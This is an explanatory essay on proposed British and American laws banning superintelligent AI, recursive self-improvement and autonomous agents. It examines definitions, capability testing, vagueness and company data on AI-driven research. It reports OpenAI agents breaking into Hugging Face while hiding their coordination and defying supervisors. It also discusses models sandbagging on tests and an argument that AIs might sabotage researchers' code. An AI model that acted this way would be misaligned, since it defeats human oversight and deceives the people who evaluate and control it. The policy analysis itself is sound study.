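Sobel introduced his bill on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbench MP about ten minutes to argue for a new law. An opponent can reply for the same time before MPs decide whether to let the bill proceed. The law firm Pinsent Masons, in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, notes that such bills very rarely become law because they get little parliamentary time. MLex, in *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026), adds that MPs often propose them to raise awareness.

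On 11 September, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill and to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. The signatories came from several parties and included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*). This support is unusually broad for a backbench bill, but the Commons and Lords together have well over a thousand members.

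The government had already refused to back a ban, but it was "exploring" narrower measures against risks to national security, as Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. Burnham later promised to put AI at the centre of the G20 presidency and to develop a new global code, which partly meets the letter's international request but does not commit him to a prohibition.

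Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already. He argued that the country lacks the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

Copyright law and the shortage of data centres are a weak substitute for a ban. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, said that Narayan was overstating the law, because a developer may train on material that it owns or has licensed. A developer that uses other people's work without permission risks a civil lawsuit, but probably not a criminal charge. The shortage of data centres could end, and companies can already work around it. Researchers at Google DeepMind's London headquarters, for example, can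 direct training runs in other countries. ControlAI's draft would cover such a run if a substantial part of the technical or organisational work took place in Britain.

The bill's second reading, at which MPs first debate the principle of a bill, was set for Friday 13 November. On Fridays reserved for backbench bills, those low on the list usually come up after the time for debate has run out, and a single MP can then block one by calling out "object". Sobel's bill probably got no debate that day. On 18 November, Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described a debate led by Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, as the first on the subject, which suggests that MPs had not debated Sobel's bill five days earlier. Lake had planned to use a Commons debate on 26 October to call for limits on superintelligence and an international agreement, according to Mansfield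 (2026), in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*.

Without government support, the bill is very unlikely to pass. A narrower law on national security is more plausible, since ministers have said they are considering one.

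## Can superintelligence be defined clearly enough to ban?

A prosecutor enforcing one of these bans would have to prove that a system was a superintelligence, or that someone was trying to build one or recklessly risking its creation. People do not agree on what superintelligence means. In January 2026 Baroness Lloyd, a British technology minister, told the House of Lords that it was "the subject of ongoing debate regarding its definition and whether it is achievable", according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026).

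Legislators could define a clearer offence based on something a developer does, such as training a large model without permission, but it would also cover many systems that are nowhere near superintelligent.

### The definitions, tried on three systems

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the term popular, defined superintelligence as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The 2025 statement similarly describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

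Under the summary that Sanders and Casar published in early September, a system is illegal if it meets either of two tests. The performance test covers systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that "can easily be modified" to do so. The disempowerment test covers systems able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", for instance by overthrowing the US government.

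The test in ControlAI's British draft is whether a system threatens national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" state authorities such as the police. The draft doesn't mention intelligence. Before he introduced his bill, Sobel wrote in PoliticsHome that a superintelligence would be "a threat actor in its own right" rather than a weapon for a country to use.

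The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill that Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a year earlier, contains another statutory definition of superintelligence. The AI must have three traits: it can work autonomously for long stretches towards broad objectives, it matches or exceeds people in "most domains or tasks", and it might be able to change itself in ways that escape human control. AI that "can easily be modified" to have all three also counts. The bill would set up a federal testing programme to tell Congress, among other things, whether AI systems could reach superintelligence, but it would not ban superintelligence. A loose definition therefore matters less than it would in a law that could send people to prison for building AI that meets it.

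Suppose an inspector comes across these three systems in December 2026:

- A maths model is better at mathematics than any living person, but worse than an average professional at most other work.
- A team consists of 5,000 copies of an ordinary model. Each copy is about as good as a competent office worker, and the copies divide up the work and check each other's results.
- An unfinished model falls just short of people in most subjects. Two more weeks of training, costing $50,000, would take it well past the best experts in nearly all of them.

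| Definition | Maths model | Team of ordinary models | Unfinished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's | No | Only if the team as a whole greatly exceeds people at nearly everything | Not until after the extra training |
| The 2025 statement's | No | Unclear, because "all humans" is ambiguous | Not yet, but the extra training would be forbidden development |
| American ban, performance test (early summary) | Probably not | Yes, and a single copy might be enough | Yes, if two weeks of training counts as easy |
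| American ban, disempowerment test | Very unlikely | Possibly | Only if it already has the ability |
| British draft | Only if its mathematics endangers national security | Possibly | Only if it is already a threat, but the extra training could be a crime |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's | No | Only if it can also work alone for long periods and might change itself | Yes, if the training is easy and would give it all three traits |

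The maths model is legal under every definition that depends on breadth, however good it becomes at mathematics. The British draft is the most likely to cover it, because much of modern encryption depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, and a model that solved them might expose the communications of the police and intelligence services. The draft could also cover a program that can only hack. That makes sense if the aim is to protect the state, but few people would call such a program superintelligent.

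Whether a team of AI copies counts as superintelligent depends on whether the law counts the copies separately. Bostrom's book allows for a "collective superintelligence" made up of many smaller intellects. The statement's "all humans" could mean each person alone or everyone working together, and a team that beats any one person might still lose to a large company. The question already matters in practice, because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face worked together. Axios reports that they tried to hide their coordination and admitted to one another that they were going against their supervisors' instructions. If the law counts each copy separately, a developer can stay legal by running more copies instead of building a better model. If it counts them together, somebody has to decide when separate programs become one system. Two companies' agents that exchange emails about an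 invoice presumably shouldn't count as one.

Whether either American definition covers an unfinished model depends on the word "easily", but neither sets a limit in money, time or skill. Work that takes two weeks and $50,000 is easy for a frontier developer and hard for a student. Without wording that covers unfinished models, though, a company could stop training just below the threshold, pass the inspection and finish training in two weeks.

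### Where to draw the line

Uneven abilities complicate every definition based on performance. An AI system can beat every expert in one subject and fail at something most teenagers find easy, and a single overall score hides that difference. Terms like "virtually all", "most" and "a broad range" leave unclear how many tasks a system can fail and still count as superintelligent. A company could deliberately leave a few gaps, for example by never training its model on law or music, and then argue in court that the model does not outperform people at *essentially all* tasks.

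A legal definition also has to specify which people the AI is compared with. A model that drafts contracts better than most adults but worse than most lawyers matches human performance if the comparison is with adults in general, but not if it is with lawyers. The sponsors of the American ban have not described the standard consistently. Their summary used "match or exceed", but a statement from Sanders' office quoted in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* used "surpass". Sanders himself wrote on X of a mind "smarter than any human, capable of operating independently beyond our control", which adds two conditions missing from both the summary and the statement.

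The difference between matching and surpassing human performance could decide whether products already on sale are legal. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day the sponsors announced their bill, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios. If he was right, Astra could have met the performance test in the bill's summary. The text that Sanders and Casar introduced later that month raised the threshold to systems that outperform people.

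However, the rule on precursors lowers the threshold again. Del Schlangen reported in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026 that the introduced text defines a precursor characteristic as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that has even one of them. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said that current models can get round restrictions to hack into computers and can automate AI research. Both abilities are on the list, so Schlangen concludes that the bill would outlaw companies' current frontier models.

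Schlangen's conclusion seems right if the sponsors described current models correctly. Casar told Roll Call that the bill would not pause all AI, and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. A narrow system that only reads scans would remain legal, but a general model that helps biologists with their research might be banned if it could also hack.

A high bar avoids this problem, but the ban may then apply only once the dangerous system is already running, as with Larkfield's Heron. Mowshowitz points out that the statement's most vocal opponents think superintelligence is still years away, so by their account a ban would hardly affect AI development for now. That is a fair answer to anyone worried about today's products, but it does not solve the problem of the ban applying too late.

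One answer is to set the legal limit below the level thought to be dangerous, with a margin large enough to cover test error and the progress developers make between inspections. If inspections happen every six months, the margin has to cover at least six months of progress. Reason cites an estimate by Model Evaluation and Threat Research that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. At that pace, a margin that used to cover six months of progress would cover only three. A bigger margin would outlaw a larger number of useful models, and nobody knows exactly where the danger level is.

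### Testing for something nobody should build

A system's abilities can be tested only once it is finished. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre calls it dangerous to build a system first and judge the danger afterwards. A company that has spent a fortune on a system will be under enormous pressure to use it, and other people will be tempted to steal or leak it.

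The disempowerment test also can't be run directly, because it would be unsafe to let a system try to overthrow a government. Inspectors would have to use simulations or test smaller abilities, such as hacking, and then argue about whether the results show that the system could take over. In a trial, experts for the prosecution and the defence could disagree about this, and there would be no past cases to settle it.

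The developer also wants its system to do badly, because a high score on a test for superintelligence could shut the company down. Companies usually try to get the best performance out of their models on benchmarks, but here staff might use weak prompts or leave out useful tools, and the model itself might deliberately underperform. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill accounts for this by including hidden capabilities in its definition of "scheming behavior", and it calls for blind evaluations and for testers as capable as sophisticated attackers. Under ControlAI's draft, inspectors could stop the developer from keeping the design or detailed results of a test, which would make it harder to train a model to fail the next one.

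These measures would help, but a low score would not prove that the ability is absent. Inspectors could give the model extra training to look for hidden or nearly finished abilities, but this might create the system that the law forbids. The cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, called the proposal naive about the complexities of benchmarking and warned that it would leave room for authoritarians to manipulate the rules. He was responding to the September summary, but the problem applies to any ban that depends on a test score, because whoever chooses the test strongly influences which companies fail.

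### Fair notice

Vague definitions are a particular problem in criminal law, because people should be able to find out whether something is a crime before they do it, and officials should not be free to decide afterwards whom to punish. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that gave longer prison terms to people with past convictions for crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". The clause was too vague because judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and then guess how risky it was.

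The phrase "could lead to" in the American bill has a similar weakness, because a judge would have to guess whether a chain of future research would end in superintelligence. A prosecutor would have a stronger case with one of the six listed traits, although some of those are vague too. One is the capacity to "greatly accelerate" AI research, and Schlangen notes that people could argue about how much acceleration is great. Schlangen also reports that the penalties apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones, so a developer could not rely on having misjudged what the bill prohibits as a defense.

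The European Convention on Human Rights requires criminal offences to be reasonably foreseeable. British judges can declare that an Act of Parliament conflicts with the Convention, but they cannot strike the Act down, so Parliament decides whether to change it.

On the other hand, many criminal laws work without precise boundaries. American antitrust law makes agreements "in restraint of trade" a crime, and in 1913 the Supreme Court upheld it against the complaint that businesspeople could not tell how much restraint was too much. In England, a doctor whose gross negligence kills a patient can go to prison, and the jury decides whether the negligence was bad enough to be criminal. In 2004 the Court of Appeal rejected the argument that this offence was too vague. Even in *Johnson*, the court accepted that judges and juries can usually decide whether something a person actually did created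 a "substantial risk", the phrase ControlAI uses in its recklessness offence.

Dean Ball objected to the 2025 statement. Mowshowitz reports that the physicist Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, replied that people rightly called for a ban on child labour without first defining "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice. Both have a point, because they are talking about different stages. A campaign can begin with a vague demand. Legislators eventually defined "child" by age, which an inspector can check against a birth certificate, but nobody has found a similar number for superintelligence.

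The comparison with negligence also has limits. In a medical negligence case, jurors can hear from other doctors about how a competent doctor behaves, and judges have many past cases to guide them. Nobody has experience of superintelligence, and the first prosecution for actually creating one would come only after it existed. Until then, cautious companies would probably avoid any work that an unclear ban might cover. Supporters of a ban may welcome that, but companies would also abandon some harmless and useful systems, and the least cautious companies would gain an advantage.

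### Ways around the problem

Legislators can avoid some of these difficulties by banning precursors, which are easier to observe than superintelligence. ControlAI would have the Home Secretary list four skills: hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing high-risk technology. A separate rule would cover automated AI research. Each skill counts only if the AI can use it independently, without real direction from people. An AI that can only help a human programmer find security flaws would therefore not count as having the hacking skill.

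But the draft defines these skills broadly. Suppose a start-up trains an agent to run an online shop. The owner provides a bank account, and the agent chooses the stock, sets prices and pays for advertising out of the profits. This looks very much like the money skill, which includes independently directing a business that earns enough to buy services. Under the draft, work designed to materially improve one of the skills counts as work designed to help develop superintelligence, so read literally, the start-up's staff could be guilty of the most serious offence in the bill. High-risk technology includes vehicles that can cause physical harm, so the draft might also cover an AI that designs delivery vans. A court might well reject such a literal reading, but the staff would not know that beforehand.

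Banning the intention to build superintelligence would let prosecutors act before anyone builds it. Evidence of intent is easy to find now because several companies have said openly that they want to build superintelligence. Soon after the law passed, companies would probably remove that evidence by renaming their projects and taking the word out of their mission statements, and outsiders would learn less about what they were doing. A court would also still need a definition of superintelligence to decide whether someone intended to build it.

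A regulator's list can give developers clearer notice, and officials can update it as the technology changes. ControlAI's draft lets the Home Secretary add new skills with Parliament's approval and set test thresholds as evidence that a skill has materially improved. The thresholds would not be conclusive, because someone with relevant expertise would make the final judgement. That makes the rule harder to cheat, but it gives honest developers less certainty. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill is more cautious about delegating this power. It initially applies to systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the energy secretary could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it. This guards against an official rewriting the rules to favour a friend's company, though Congress might take years to agree.

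Lists also have gaps. American drug law names the substances it bans. When chemists began to sell slightly altered versions, Congress added a rule in 1986 against drugs "substantially similar" to the listed ones. A list of AI abilities would probably need a catch-all too, which would bring back some of the vagueness.

Finally, the law could make developers prove that their systems should be allowed. Marcus prefers this to a permanent ban. He quotes Aguirre's proposal that companies be allowed to build systems with more combined intelligence, generality and autonomy only after showing "with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that they can control them. Aguirre's *How to not build AGI* would also make developers of systems high in all three properties pay for any harm those systems cause, even without proof of carelessness. A developer could avoid this strict liability by showing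 that its system is weak, narrow or passive.

This arrangement largely solves the problem of fair notice. The crime would be training a system without approval, which a court can establish from records. Similarly, a company that sells an unapproved drug breaks the law even if a jury would think the drug safe. The law still has to specify who needs approval, and Aguirre wants prohibitions to have definitions "as crisp as possible". He again relies on compute, which he admits is only "a proxy for capability, which is then a proxy for risk".

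The regulator would still have to use the same imperfect tests to decide which systems to approve. Unlike a criminal court, which must give the defendant the benefit of the doubt, it could refuse whenever the evidence was unclear. But a strict regulator would reject many safe systems along with the dangerous ones, because it is very hard for a developer to prove that a general model lacks an ability.

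## Can recursive self-improvement be told apart from ordinary AI work?

Recursive self-improvement is easy to tell from ordinary AI work only at the extremes, with a program that completes lines of code at one end and a system that designs and trains its own successors without human oversight at the other. The leading AI companies now work somewhere in between. Legislators can still choose a cut-off, but each proposal so far sets a different one.

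The question has become more pressing since the bills of September 2026. In November, Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) on X. He then told a podcast that a "skinny bill" against RSI would be a priority in the new Congress and might win Republican support, according to Reason.

### One turn of the loop

AI research goes in rounds. Suppose a researcher at Larkfield suspects that models would learn faster if they were trained on easy problems before hard ones. She writes code that sorts the training data by difficulty. She trains two small models, one on sorted data and one on shuffled data, and gives both the same test. If sorting helps, she tries it on bigger models, because many methods that help small models don't help large ones. If sorting helps those too, Larkfield uses it to train its next model.

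An AI can take over any of these steps, from the idea to the training of the new model. The work becomes recursive when the new model does some of the steps in the next round better than the old one did. If Wren designed an excellent weather model, the work wouldn't be recursive, because weather models don't do AI research.

*Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* explains what a person contributes to such a process. An open-loop system carries out a plan but cannot change it in response to the results, so somebody else has to improve it. A closed-loop system observes the results and adjusts. At Larkfield, the researcher closes the loop by reading the test scores and deciding what to try next, but if Wren does this instead, the loop closes without her.

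Popular definitions of recursive self-improvement differ on how much of the work the AI has to do. On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) uses the term for "when AI systems help train their successors", which could cover a single AI-written line in the training code. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a process in which AI systems "build, test and improve themselves", which sounds as though no humans take part. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* predicts that small gains in models, tools and the software that coordinates agents will build on each other. It also finds no consensus on which signals should trigger closer monitoring or a pause.

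### From code completion to no human in the loop

The stages between the extremes look roughly like this:

| Stage | What the AI does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Code completion | Suggests the next lines of a program | Choose, write and check everything else |
| Automatic tuning | Tries many settings for a training run and keeps the best | Decide what to vary and what counts as best |
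| AI-made training data | Writes or grades the examples that another model learns from | Design the training and choose which data to use |
| Agents running experiments | Turns a question into code, runs the test and reports the result | Choose the questions and judge the answers |
| AI setting the research agenda | Decides which questions to pursue | Approve the plans, supply the computers and stop the work if necessary |
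| No human in the loop | Does every step, trains a successor and hands the work over to it | Nothing, though they may find out afterwards |

The table ranks the stages by how much people hand over to AI, and handing over more is not necessarily more dangerous. A weak model in full charge of a research programme would achieve little. Conitzer's system trained a small language model from a single prompt with very little human help, and the resulting model was not very good. A much stronger agent that only runs experiments for other people could greatly speed up a frontier developer's work. AI-made training data can pass a model's unwanted behaviour on to its successor without anyone choosing this, even though it looks harmless by comparison.

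### Where the proposals draw the line

ControlAI's rule in *A Narrow Path* would prohibit one "found system", meaning an AI produced by mathematical optimisation, from improving another. Automatic tuning would be legal if a person wrote the tuning program, because that program isn't a found system, even if it ran unattended for a month. Using training data written by a language model seems to be illegal, even when people stay in charge of the training. Miotti would leave borderline cases, such as code completion, to the courts.

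The Sanders and Casar bill instead regulates systems based on what they can do. Its first precursor characteristic is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. A model with that capacity would be illegal even if its owner used it only to prepare tax returns and never released it outside the company. Reason reports that the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it.

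The bill's reach depends largely on whether "automate" means the whole research process or any part of it. If it means the whole process, the bill might affect no system that exists today. If a part is enough, an agent that runs experiments would be illegal, and a tuning program might be too. The sponsors seem to favour the broader reading, since they said in September that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI".

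Khanna's planned ban targets the far end of the table, because it covers models that, in Stan's words, "recursively self-improve". Read literally, "self-improve" might not apply to Larkfield, because Wren improved Heron and never changed itself. Khanna's lawyers would presumably close that gap before he introduced the bill.

ControlAI's later British draft lets people delegate a lot of work to AI as long as they approve each material stage beforehand. Under that rule, agents could run experiments and an AI could propose the research agenda.

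Another approach defines the forbidden work by its consequences. A draft amendment on the House Rules Committee's website describes AI that can "autonomously improve" AI capabilities, but only "in a manner that creates a reasonable risk" of certain harms, one of which concerns people's ability to oversee the system or shut it down. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, accompanies a book arguing against superintelligence and would similarly bar activities that materially advance toward it. These wordings would not cover Conitzer's experiment. However, a prosecutor would have to prove where a line of research was heading, the same difficulty the American bill creates with "could lead to".

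### How far the companies have gone

Anthropic's model Claude wrote over 90% of the code the company added in September 2026, according to a securities filing that Infobae reported on in October. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. These figures don't show whether Claude or the engineers came up with the ideas, and 45 times as much code certainly doesn't mean 45 times as much research.

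Anthropic published a more relevant estimate in a September post on measuring the pace of AI development. In August, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind this estimate, so the level depends on what they classified as leading. The rise is better evidence than the level because a consistent error would affect both months.

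Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. Outsiders therefore cannot check the most important inference, that AI caused most of the acceleration.

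In *Research Acceleration: The Jagged Frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated how often its agents complete research tasks from staff without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Success varied from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Staff choose which tasks to hand over, so the 46% does not mean that agents do nearly half of OpenAI's research. But the company relies on them heavily. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or more than half a million dollars over a working year.

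In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. In November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported.

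The two statements may conflict, or things may have changed in a few weeks. Kavukcuoglu may also have meant only that AI helps to build its successors, which is compatible with people steering 88% of the code changes. In that loose sense, all three companies are already doing recursive self-improvement, though none of their figures describes a loop without people in it.

The companies' agents already run experiments, and judging by Claude's 26%, AI appears to be starting to set some of the agenda at Anthropic. A ban that covered any research in which agents run experiments would force all three companies to reorganise their research immediately, while one that applied only when no human was in the loop might not change anything they do today.

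### Too weak or too broad

In the forum thread about *A Narrow Path*, the reader who called the rule on AIs improving AIs either too unpopular or too weak also doubted that a safety plan needed it, thinking that it dealt with few dangers the plan's other prohibitions missed, or dealt with them badly. The reader preferred a plan with a lower "safety tax" (the burden of making AI safe) that kept the other three prohibitions and relied more on reacting to problems as they appeared.

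ControlAI replies that the rule covers only found systems. That should reassure a bank, which can keep almost all its programs, but it offers little reassurance to frontier developers, because the AIs that write their code and run their experiments are found systems.

The rule would burden these developers much more now than in 2024. If Anthropic had to keep Claude away from the development of new models, people would have to resume work they have mostly stopped doing by hand. Supporters could answer that this is why the rule is urgent, and that it will be even harder to introduce in another two years.

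The complaint that the rule adds little to the other prohibitions is harder to assess. If a regulator strictly enforced the ban on unbounded AI, Larkfield could not have trained Wren, and Wren could not have designed Heron's training method. But a regulator will sometimes accept a bad safety case, and then the rule on AIs improving AIs is a useful second barrier. Someone else in the thread thought the plan's main weakness was that governments cannot easily block better algorithms by monitoring large data centres. That is a good argument for some rule about the research itself.

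### Lines that somebody could measure

A law could limit the share of research that AI does, for example to half. But that share would be a poor guide to how fast research goes, as Jones (2025) shows in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. In his model, AI's effect on a field depends on the share of tasks it performs, but also on how productive it is at them and how much the remaining tasks slow overall progress.

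A simplified calculation shows how much these factors matter. Suppose a project consists of tasks that people do one after another, and AI takes over a share *s* of the work and does it *k* times as fast. The project then takes (1 − *s*) + *s*/*k* of the original time. If AI takes over 90% of the work at twice human speed, the project goes about 1.8 times as fast. If AI does the same 90% at ten times human speed, the project goes about 5.3 times as fast, so the share of work done by AI doesn't by itself determine the speedup.

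If AI took over 26% of the work and did it instantly, the project would go only about 1.35 times as fast. METR's doubling measures model improvement, not project time, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that AI also speeds up work that people lead, or lets them try many more ideas at once. A limit on the share of AI-led work would not account for either effect. A company close to the limit could also lower its AI-led share by counting more staff meetings as research.

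Limiting the speed of the loop comes closer to what people fear. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* starts from a system that can fully automate AI research. A company that built one could soon run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Progress would then keep accelerating if each improvement sped up research by more than enough to offset the next one being harder to find. If that happened, an inspector who measured the speed every six months might find out too late.

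Progress can also speed up for other reasons. Google DeepMind credited the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment, so a company that simply bought more chips could break a speed limit. Anthropic's experience suggests that people would also argue about the measurements. Its safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies if the company observes or expects the speed-up. On 10 November 2026, five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold based on what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones. METR had criticised the company's August risk report for understating the acceleration.

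Human approval is the easiest of these lines to enforce in court, because somebody either approved the work or didn't. It suits large training runs, which are few and expensive, but not small experiments. Suppose Larkfield's agents propose 200 experiments a day and each takes a person fifteen minutes to review. Reviewing them all would take 50 hours a day, or more than six full-time jobs. If the agents become ten times as productive, Larkfield will need over sixty reviewers, and its managers will be tempted to let people approve plans without reading them. ControlAI's draft reduces the amount of reviewing by requiring approval only for *material* stages, but then a court has to decide which stages are material.

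Approval by a company's own staff also doesn't stop the company when they want to go ahead. Larkfield's staff would gladly have approved the September run, because they wanted Heron. Requiring an employee's approval can stop an AI from starting a project that nobody knows about, but to stop the company itself, the approval has to come from outside it. The most workable rule is probably a form of licensing that requires outside approval for large training runs that use an AI-designed method. Even this rule would have missed Heron, whose training run was small, unless it also covered small runs.

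Governments don't yet have the data to enforce any of these lines. Representatives George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, have proposed a bill to collect it first. Their Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation track how well AI systems do AI research on their own, according to Whitesides' office (*Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*). Under testing agreements with the companies, federal evaluators could ask for internal figures, including estimates of how much work AI completes without human review and the methods behind those estimates. Pre-release evaluations would also test a model's ability to do AI research.

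The bill responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked for tools to control the pace of automated AI development. It doesn't ban anything, so it would disappoint anyone who thinks the danger is close. But a legislator who wants to limit unreviewed AI work needs to know how much of it happens now.

### Would an AI want to improve itself?

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that an AI able to improve itself would usually have good reason not to. Much of the worry about self-improvement rests on the assumption that such an AI would improve itself, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. Salib uses words like "want" and "fear" as shorthand for how a goal-seeking system would act, whether or not it has feelings.

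People worry that a more capable AI would have goals that conflict with theirs, and Salib thinks an AI should have the same worry about its successor. Suppose developers reward an AI for making paper clips, and it makes them by bending metal. It may learn to value the bending rather than the paper clips. If it then trains a stronger AI with the same reward, the new one may find that casting is more efficient and learn to value that instead. The successor would make more paper clips, but it would compete with the older AI for metal.

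Salib supports this with an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests with keys. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was sensible. When the researchers later gave the AI twice as many keys as chests, it went on collecting keys it couldn't use, because it had learned a goal that only resembled the one they had rewarded.

Making exact copies would not necessarily solve the AI's problem. If each copy values only the metal it bends itself, the copies become competitors. Faster hardware would be safer, but Salib thinks even this could change the AI's priorities.

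Whether an AI would hold back from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: recognising the risk, improving AI, and aligning the improved AI with its own goals. Salib expects them to arrive in that order because each is harder than the last. Most people can understand why a misaligned AI would be dangerous, a few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. An AI would then understand the danger before it could improve itself, and would wait until it had solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, at least if AIs can control the pace. They might even cooperate to slow people down, for example by adding bugs to researchers' code.

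So far, companies rather than AIs have decided when to train the next model, and METR found that progress was speeding up. An AI can run an experiment on a researcher's instructions without wanting a successor. Salib's argument also doesn't cover narrow tools that people use to improve AI but that have no awareness of their own goals. He calls these tools a serious danger and says that attempts to build them deserve close scrutiny.

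The argument is also less reassuring because the AIs most willing to improve themselves could be the ones that people would least want to become more powerful. An AI with a simple goal might find it fairly easy to check that its successor shared that goal, while one with complicated, humanlike values would find this much harder and have more reason to wait.

Salib's argument affects who a ban should apply to. If he is right, a rule against models improving themselves on their own initiative would rarely matter, but a rule against developers ordering their models to do the work would matter as much as before. Salib would rather have regulators concentrate on dangers such as hacking and deception. Governments also couldn't rely on reluctant AIs to prevent self-improvement, since an AI that secretly sabotages its developer's research is already out of control.

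## Can unbounded or fully autonomous agents be banned as a class?

A government could ban unbounded AI, but a strict ban would cover nearly every general agent on the market, because nobody can yet show in advance what a general agent will be unable to do. The main difficulty with banning fully autonomous agents, which sounds narrower, is that anyone with a capable model can turn it into an agent by adding a short program.

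### What a developer would have to show

ControlAI's brief includes a rule on unbounded AI that puts the burden of proof on the developer, so a regulator wouldn't need to find anything wrong with a system. The developer's safety case has to cover "capabilities of concern". Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that these would include any ability a country considers dangerous or illegal, such as helping to develop biological weapons. The developer therefore has to rule out a list of abilities, which is easier than predicting everything the system might do.

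Safety cases are common in industries such as nuclear power. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes a safety case as an organised, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer typically writes it before a major decision, an independent third party reviews it, and a board or regulator then decides. "Safe enough" is a lower standard than proof, and how demanding it is depends largely on how strictly the regulator interprets it.

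The brief applies to development, so a developer would need to have its argument ready before training. In its later campaign plan, ControlAI asks companies to demonstrate that an AI will not use forbidden capabilities "before they run it". Under that version, Larkfield could train Wren first and base its argument on the finished model. Read literally, however, the rule would stop Larkfield from testing Wren, because testing a model means running it.

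### A case that succeeds and one that fails

Suppose a company wants to build a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, like Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, and must first show that the model could not hack. The model outputs only the coordinates of a protein's atoms, which it predicts from the sequence of the protein's building blocks. It therefore has no way to log in to a bank or talk anyone into revealing a password, and the company undertakes not to connect it to software that could do such things. The engineers choose the output format when they design the model, so they can make this argument before training starts. The argument would hold even if the model predicted shapes far better than anyone expected.

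Miotti would be confident in such an argument, though he adds that 100% certainty is always hard. The company would have more trouble ruling out help with biological weapons, because somebody might use an accurate protein model to design a toxin. To rule that out, it would need other evidence, such as controls on who can use the model.

Now suppose Larkfield wants to train a general agent that does office work over the internet. The agent will read web pages, send emails and run programs, and Larkfield also has to rule out hacking. Restricting the output format no longer helps, because text can be a program or a stolen password. Larkfield could try to keep everything about hacking out of the training data, but the agent needs to know how to program, and finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit it. To deal with this problem, ControlAI's British draft would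 make the Secretary of State require developers to filter their training data and to manage harmless skills that could carry over to dangerous ones.

Larkfield could instead promise to train the agent to refuse, but that would be evidence only about the situations the company thought to test. Miotti compares this kind of training to giving treats to an animal nobody understands and hitting it with a stick when it misbehaves, which reveals little about how it will behave somewhere new. Larkfield's safety case fails, and under the brief the company may not start training.

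### What researchers can predict before training

Larkfield might try to forecast the agent's abilities from its training compute. Researchers can forecast a language model's *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text. Loss tends to follow a power law, roughly L = aC^(−b), where C is training compute and researchers estimate a and b from smaller models. If b is 0.05, using ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%. But a regulator wants to know whether the model can break into a hospital's computers, and can't tell that directly from the loss.

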